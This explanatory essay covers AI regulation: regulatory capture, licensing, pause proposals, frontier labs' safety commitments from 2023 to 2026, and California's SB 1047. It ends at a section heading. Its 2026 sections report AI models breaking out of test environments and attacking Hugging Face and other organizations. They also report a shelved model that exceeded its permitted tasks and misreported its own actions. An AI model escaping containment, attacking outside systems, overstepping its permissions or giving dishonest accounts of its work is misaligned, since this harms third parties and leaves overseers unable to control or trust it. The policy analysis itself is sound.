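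In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence, Lindsey Gailmard and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and argued that many proposals don't fit the harm they are meant to prevent. Safety, privacy, accuracy and fairness sometimes conflict, so one law can't maximize them all. A licensing agency would have to decide which comes first without agreed ways of measuring any of them. Guha and colleagues cautioned against heavy regulation before lawmakers had settled such questions. An agency that can't design its own tests may have to borrow them from the companies it licenses, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

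### Why a company might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his article. Economists had often explained regulation as a way to correct market failures. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that the regulation operates "primarily for its benefit".

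The theory depends on who has a reason to organize. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each and gives the resulting $500 million to five companies. Each company gains $100 million, so it can afford lawyers, lobbyists and years of meetings. No customer will spend a day fighting over $5. Politicians hear mostly from the companies, even though the customers lose as much in total as the companies gain.

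A rule can also favor large companies without giving them any money. A licence that costs $10 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork would take 0.02 percent of annual revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion, but half from a start-up that brings in $20 million. The large company may even profit if the licence discourages a rival that would have taken $200 million of its business.

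Sam Peltzman, another economist, found this pattern in rules that may do good overall. Proving to the FDA that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can bear the expense much more easily than small innovators. Conversable Economist (2022) also describes his example of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law meant to make banks safer, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. These examples show that safety rules can reduce competition, but not that large companies wrote the rules for that purpose. A country may also reasonably accept fewer drug makers in return for safer drugs.

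Economists also dispute how general Stigler's theory is. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five weaknesses in his article. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays by admirers and sceptics. In one of them, Richard Epstein argues that interest groups still shape regulation but that industry often comes second to other groups. Capture is therefore a risk to look for in each law, and no one can tell from the theory alone whether a particular AI law would suffer from it.

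### The fear for open models

Several prominent people in AI thought licensing would be a clear case of regulatory capture. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed an old comparison from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because a ban let them sell illegal alcohol at high prices. Andreessen considered many AI safety campaigners Baptists. In his view, the bootleggers were executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors.

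Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped start Google's deep learning research, argued in the autumn of 2023 that some large companies were encouraging fear of human extinction from AI because they didn't want to compete with open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

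They had good grounds to worry about open models. Anderljung and colleagues suggest safeguards that include identity checks on users, limits on retraining and the ability to withdraw a model quickly if it proves dangerous. These all depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so a developer that lets anyone download the weights can apply none of them, however small or well-meaning it is. Strict licence conditions could therefore end open release of the most capable models without explicitly banning it. Some supporters of regulation want that result. Tegmark called for strict control of open models and compared sharing them to handing out blueprints for biological weapons, according to The Decoder.

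Concentration also has a safety argument in its favor. Altman told the Senate that it is easier to keep a careful eye on a few companies than on many. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, fewer teams usually mean less danger. But a few licensed companies would also have more power over everyone else and more influence over the agency that oversees them.

A person's motive for giving a warning doesn't determine whether it is true. The Baptists could have been right about the harm alcohol does, even if bootleggers profited from the ban. Many signatories of the extinction statement were professors who sold no AI. The critics had interests too, since Meta was giving its models away and Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups.

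### Exemptions, lobbying and the value of having no rules

Supporters of licensing use thresholds to answer the complaint about small companies. Anderljung and colleagues suggested exempting any model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure that California later adopted. They estimated that training a model at that threshold would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone. A company that can spend that much on one model can also pay for safety tests, and a university laboratory would stay far below the threshold.

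This protection weakens with time, because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about an eighth of that in three years and will fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep covering the same abilities brings smaller and smaller companies under the rule, while leaving it alone lets dangerous models fall outside the rule. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve, and considered government subsidies to help small developers comply.

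How companies respond to specific proposed rules is better evidence of their motives than a speech. A large company has a financial reason to support a licence that costs it $50 million and protects $200 million of its business, but not an audit that might delay its best model and lose it $1 billion in sales. Capture theory therefore predicts that large companies will welcome regulation in general and resist the parts that could stop them.

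One case from 2026 fits this prediction. In 2023 Altman had asked the Senate for independent audits. In September 2026 Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. If strict audits mainly protected OpenAI from competition, it would have had a reason to support them, though a company may also have honest objections to how a particular bill is written.

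Companies can also lobby, fund research or spend on election campaigns to avoid having any rules at all. Stigler's reasoning applies equally well here, because a few companies gain a lot from the absence of a rule while the risk is spread over everyone.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence and how. The experts worried mostly about ending up with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems politicians discuss) in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Influence through the companies' prestige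 and influence over the media each came up in 7.

The study reports what 17 people believed, so it doesn't show how much lobbying changed any law. But it does weaken the idea that capture is mainly an argument against regulation, because the same companies might obtain a licensing rule that keeps out rivals one year and defeat an audit law the next. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research and better access for groups outside the industry. Anderljung and colleagues add waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated.

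### Would a pause have made anyone safer?

A pause is simpler than a licence and gives companies fewer details to bargain over. Most objections to a pause are about what would happen during it and just after.

Companies could keep buying chips during a pause. If the resources for the largest training run kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, in line with past growth in development costs, a company could make its next run almost twice as large after a six-month pause and about 12 times as large after a two-year pause. AI ability would then jump suddenly instead of rising in several smaller steps, and society would have less chance to learn from each step. Researchers would also keep finding better methods, because a limit on compute doesn't stop that work.

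Limiting the size of each step would reduce this danger. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that standards could forbid large jumps beyond the largest model that has already proved safe. If each new run could be at most twice as large as the last, a company would need four runs to use a 12-fold stockpile, with tests after each. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training right away, although they could still use them to serve customers. This approach would complicate the proposal because it requires a regulator that stays in place after the pause ends.

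Critics also feared that careful companies would stop while careless ones, or China, caught up. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. The first claim is doubtful for close rivals. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that DeepMind developed Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. A pause could let a rival that close overtake the leader unless it covered both companies.

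Tegmark thought that the China problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to defeat regulation. He argued that the Chinese government had been stricter with its technology companies than the American government, and that it did not want one of them to build a superintelligence that could overthrow it. Anthony Aguirre, who organized the letter for the institute, pointed out that China already required approval for chatbots. That requirement shows that the Chinese government can slow its companies' releases, but not that it would hold back its own military or accept foreign inspectors, and a long pause would need some way to check both.

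Altman asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first six ended. He preferred tests that a model must pass before training. By the hearing, Marcus had moved in the same direction. He said he had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally", and that he would hold back mass release until developers had made a good case that it was safe. The institute conceded its reforms would take longer than six months and hoped a pause would help create the political will for them. Tegmark later asked for a pause on stronger models until they met agreed safety standards. Such a pause has no fixed length and works much like a licence.

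If AI would speed up medicine, delaying it also means that some people die who could have been saved. About 0.7 percent of the world's population dies each year. On the very optimistic assumption that AGI would end nearly all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, about 0.7 percent of people would die because of a one-year delay. Among people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.35 points for a six-month delay. Cures would take time to develop and distribute, so fewer people would die from waiting than this assumes. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay, as Bostrom did in 2003.

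Some supporters of a pause expect far larger benefits than that. They think a one-year pause just before AGI could improve the odds by ten points or more, because researchers could study the systems that worry them. Nobody has good evidence for such a figure. If it is roughly right, though, 2023 was probably too early for a pause, since researchers would have had only GPT-4 to study.

### Can governments be trusted with the power?

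Some critics accept that AI might kill everyone but still oppose regulation, because they expect governments to make the danger worse. A politician who wants to win the next election has little reason to protect foreigners or people not yet born, who are most of the people an extinction would harm. The same politician has strong reasons to want better weapons than rival countries have, and to help small, well-organized groups.

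These critics point out that governments regulated civilian nuclear power so strictly that it stagnated in many countries, while building thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments might similarly restrict companies' AI models while developing AI for war, propaganda and policing. Good intentions might not prevent regulation from doing harm. Environmental campaigners won strong American laws in the 1970s, and opponents of new railways and solar farms now use those laws to delay projects that would reduce pollution.

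The Senate hearing gave the critics some support. Altman had come to discuss licences for very powerful systems. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him whether songwriters would be paid when a model imitated the country singer Garth Brooks, and Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about compensation for local newspapers. These are reasonable subjects for a legislature, but they concern groups that already have lobbyists, and a law written around them could leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

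Supporters of regulation replied that they knew how often regulation fails but wanted it anyway, because they expected an unregulated race to end worse. They also said that leaving companies alone would not keep governents out of AI, since armies were already interested in it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged a "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests or authoritarian regimes, and asked what minimum powers a regulator would need and who would check them.

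Whether people support regulation depends a great deal on how dangerous they think AI is to begin with, even if they agree completely about how badly governments behave. Suppose a law would remove a quarter of the risk from AI but add a 3 percent chance of a disaster caused by the government, such as a permanent dictatorship. Someone who puts the original risk at 10 percent should oppose the law, because they would expect it to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and add 3. Someone who puts the risk at 80 percent should support it, because they would expect it to remove 20 points and add the same 3.

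They might still agree on rules that give officials little discretion. A law could require companies to publish what their most capable internal systems can do and why they think these systems are safe. Outsiders could then criticize weak arguments, and no official would have a licence to grant or refuse. Such a law would do little to stop a company that published a bad argument and went ahead anyway.

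## 2023 to 2026: how company safety promises fared under commercial pressure

Governments have less need to regulate AI companies that restrain themselves. Between 2023 and 2026 the frontier companies made many promises to do so, and some became expensive to keep. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they promised the most. Simply counting broken promises would make the least careful companies look better than they are, because a company that makes no promises can't break any.

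### OpenAI's board fires its chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company's business and had a duty to the mission of safe AGI, not to investors. On November 17, 2023, the board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

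The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had fired Sam Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that on several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The crisis is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI chose profit over safety, but strong evidence that the directors had less power than the people who could take the business elsewhere. The firing endangered a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let employees sell shares. The directors had full legal authority but could not hold out for a week.

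William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years, wrote that the crisis made him lose trust in both the old board and the company's leaders. He also described an argument over the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model rated "Critical," the highest risk level. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI promised not to release such a model unless it could lower the risk. He credited the company for this, but he was uneasy that the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

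### A fifth of the compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. On one reading, that meant 5 percent of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's total compute then tripled, the team's yearly share of it would fall below 2 percent.

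The team did not get even this much, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for compute. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI broke up the team. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

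The superalignment case is clearer than the board crisis because OpenAI had promised the team a specific share of its computing power. Only OpenAI could have published figures showing that it kept the promise, and it never published any. Safety researchers needed the same scarce chips as the teams building and running products.

Outsiders also had trouble learning about such disputes. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Saunders wrote that the shares were worth millions of dollars for some people. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported on it, and Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a June 2024 letter on the dangers of advanced AI by current and former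 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who wanted companies to let staff warn the public without punishment.

### Commitments with a way out

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

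Compliance was uneven. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. By the February deadline, Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied its models, and published the report some weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise, and Google said it was keeping its commitments.

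The frameworks also allowed companies to relax their safety requirements in some circumstances. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly and check that relaxing the requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since 2024.

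Such a clause makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, refusing to give the same instructions protects few people. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because every additional system that its developer can't control adds a new danger. If a rival's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing a second model with an independent 2 percent chance nearly doubles the total. And if several companies have such clauses, one careless company can lead all the others to loosen their safeguards.

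### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI had also promised to cap investors' returns. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and its leaders expected AGI to make it so. Once investors reached the cap, they would gain nothing by pushing for more profit.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the company. Former employees and others protested, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, looked into it. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed a restructuring that October, which removed the limit on profits and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint the company's directors. OpenAI argued that it needed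 ordinary shares to raise enough money, and that the nonprofit's stake would make it one of the richest charities in the world.

The attorneys general obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee can also stop a release. These terms are stronger than a company's own policy because state officials can enforce them and OpenAI can't change them alone.

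### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted to take more care over safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels of danger and set the safeguards each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became more dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

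Anthropic loosened the policy as its models approached the higher levels. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by certain employees with access to its systems. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop on its own while competitors raced ahead. The new policy still calls for a delay when the danger is serious, but only while Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. It also requires regular public reports on risk.

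In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, too, a leader with hostile rivals can be only as careful as its lead allows. Kaplan's reasoning may well be right for one company in a close race. If so, a company's sincerity matters less than how close its nearest competitor is, and Anthropic could never have expected to keep its original promise.

Anthropic changed its policy publicly and explained why, which is better than ignoring it. Still, a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached.

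### Warnings at OpenAI before its models attacked other companies

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models, and other organizations. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted part of the Times report.

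OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He accepted that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes his reply and also notes that Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed break-outs by their own models.

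Of the cases against the companies, this one most directly shows managers putting a release date ahead of a precaution. It does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. The employees spoke anonymously, but the Times had seen the messages.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers soon afterward. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups examining it. OpenAI denied the accusation and said all three had repeatedly mishandled sensitive information. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and would keep working with outside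 evaluators. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without the records, but if other employees believe the researchers, they will be less willing to report safety concerns.

### Models the companies held back

The same companies sometimes gave up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organizations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that Mythos Preview had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity". That month Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

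No law required Anthropic to limit the release, and doing so gave defenders of software about two months' head start. But a company also has selfish reasons to be careful with a hacking tool. Victims could trace the damage to its product and sue, and the limited release brought Anthropic a lot of publicity.

Both companies also paused training after their models attacked outside systems in the summer. Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks, becoming the second leading company to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses show that companies can stop when they want to, but both companies did so only after their models had caused harm.

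OpenAI went further in late September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it reported its own actions honestly, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

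OpenAI acted before the model could harm any customers, and it lost sales as a result. But customers would have noticed that the assistant exceeded its instructions and lied about its work, and they would not want to pay for that, so caution was largely in the company's commercial interest too. It would be harder for a company to shelve a model that customers loved and that was dangerous only to other people.

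Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. In June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had similarly written that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

Relying on companies for safety requires every serious developer to make good decisions repeatedly. If five companies each face ten independent decisions, and each decision has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all 50 are safe is about 8 percent (0.95^50). Most mistakes would not be disasters, so this calculation doesn't estimate the danger, but it shows why several examples of good conduct don't establish that companies are reliable enough. A regulator would also make mistakes, but it could catch some of the companies' mistakes.

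Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The delay might spare OpenAI some pressure from the stock market while it dealt with its safety problems. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Private investors expect a return too, so the delay changed who could press the company for profits more than it changed how much profit the company needed.

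### A prospectus that mentions extinction

Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, it warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Risks were described on 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

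In November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the price was above the range Anthropic had expected. At the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

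An investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to buy a different company's shares, because extinction would destroy every other investment too. This helps explain why investors paid so much even after such a warning. Anthropic's share price can fall if the company loses customers or pays damages, but it can't usefully reflect the risk of a disaster that would leave no one to collect a return.

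The warning is also limited evidence that the company is being candid. Companies that leave a known risk out of a prospectus can face lawsuits, so their lawyers prefer to include too much. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second kind of prospectus written for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

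Anthropic admitted that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that it might become less able to measure whether the models behave as intended. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. These risks are an externality of Anthropic's business, since they fall partly on people outside the company.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, expected shareholder pressure to conflict increasingly with Anthropic's safety commitments. The company has some protection as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Its founders also hold a special class of shares that will let them largely run the company, according to Mowshowitz.

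Anthropic's debts to suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion, some of which it must pay whether or not customers want its products. Mowshowitz gave its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 11 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay them. A long pause would be very hard to afford, even for a founder who did not care about the share price.

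### Six weeks' delay

On November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

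This was stronger evidence of restraint than the summer's pauses because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had gone further and doubted that the company's earlier call for a slowdown was genuine.

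The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thought this slightly too low. The gain is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Staff can look for better training methods, improve existing models and run smaller experiments, then use what they have learned when pretraining starts.

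Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable. Lifland expected this to matter more. If the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the delays would add up, pushing back the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

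Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But if the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by only a few days, the company loses only a few days of its technical lead. The sacrifice is large only if the delay slows progress more than Lifland thinks, or if customers leave because the next product is late. Anthropic kept selling its existing models throughout.

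The delay could still be worth much more than three days if the staff who changed jobs make the next model safer, or if better security prevents a theft. Outsiders can't easily check either outcome. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have turned to other work anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a trick, which is a reasonable hope but depends on employees feeling free to speak.

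### The race to the top

Amodei defends building frontier AI by arguing that a careful company can make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. This is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some researchers choose to work there because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

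Suppose an outside audit costs a company $20 million a year and attracts researchers worth $50 million to it. Rivals lose those researchers until they adopt audits too, so adopting them pays. A company that later dropped the audit would lose researchers again, so the standard can last without a law. But a three-month delay that cost $5 billion in sales would have to attract a hundred times as much talent to pay for itself, and a rival that kept going could win the customers. Competition for researchers should therefore work well for spreading cheap practices that outsiders can see, and badly for expensive or hidden ones. Companies may also adopt an imitation, such as a safety framework with a clause that lets them abandon it.

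Some events fit Amodei's account. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so safety practices influence where at least some leading researchers work. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own framework the following May. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. However, governments were also asking for frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and Altman's announcement came during a public outcry over the Hugging Face attack. Companies may have been responding more to politicians and bad publicity than to job candidates.

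Amodei's only evidence that competition for recruits improves safety practices is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Recruitment records would be better evidence. If many candidates refused offers because a company lacked some practice, and the company adopted it soon afterward without a scandal or a threatened law, the change could be credited to hiring pressure. Researchers would also need to check whether the practice required any sacrifice from the company and whether it survived when rivals pulled ahead. Anthropic's promise to pause failed that last test, because the company dropped it in response to competition.

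Even a real race to the top could do more harm than good. Amodei concedes that it works best when the careful company leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example improves other companies' practices and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent. If the competition Anthropic adds also leaves less time for safety research, and so raises the risk by 2 points, the risk ends up at 11 percent. Nobody has measured either effect, because that would require knowing how AI would have developed without Anthropic.

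Anthropic's six-week delay is an unusually good test of Amodei's theory because no law or incident of its own forced the company to announce it, and rivals can't match it just by publishing a document. If rivals also hold back models before anything goes wrong, that will be stronger evidence for the theory than the spread of safety frameworks. But if they use the time to catch up, other companies will have seen that delaying a model lets competitors gain ground.

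## 2024: California's vetoed bill and the cost of rules to innovation

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have turned several of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. California's legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He signed a weaker law a year later. Opponents of SB 1047 relied heavily on the argument that safety rules reduce innovation too much, and economists have measured that effect in other industries.

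### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It would also have covered any model made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. A state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

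A model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost floor, so falling chip prices would gradually have removed models from the bill's scope. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to Wiener's next bill, put the cost of a training run at the compute threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars, so a model just above it would have been exempt. The cost floor would have protected start-ups, but it could have exempted cheaper models that were just as dangerous.

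The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when done by a person. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

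Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The protocol had to describe the planned tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

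The bill required the developer to test, before release, whether the model could cause a critical harm, and to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and evaluation. The developer could make this decision without a licence or official approval, though a court could later find that it had decided badly.

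From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off that customer's access.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model whose compute cost $1 billion, those maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order. To decide whether a developer had taken the "reasonable care" the bill required, a court could compare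 its precautions with those of its competitors.

### How the bill changed and who opposed it

Wiener had already narrowed the bill a great deal. Early versions covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, whatever it cost. They required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and created a new state division to oversee them. In August Wiener removed the perjury penalty. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that lawmakers also replaced the division with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. The amendments also stopped the attorney general from seeking fines for poor precautions that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat.

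Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Dario Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Fiona Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticized it. Mission Local later recalled that eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

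The state senate passed the bill in the spring by 32 votes to 1. The final votes in August were closer, 48 to 16 in the assembly and 30 to 9 in the senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which suggests that they expected to lose more from its duties than they would gain from weaker competition.

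### The veto

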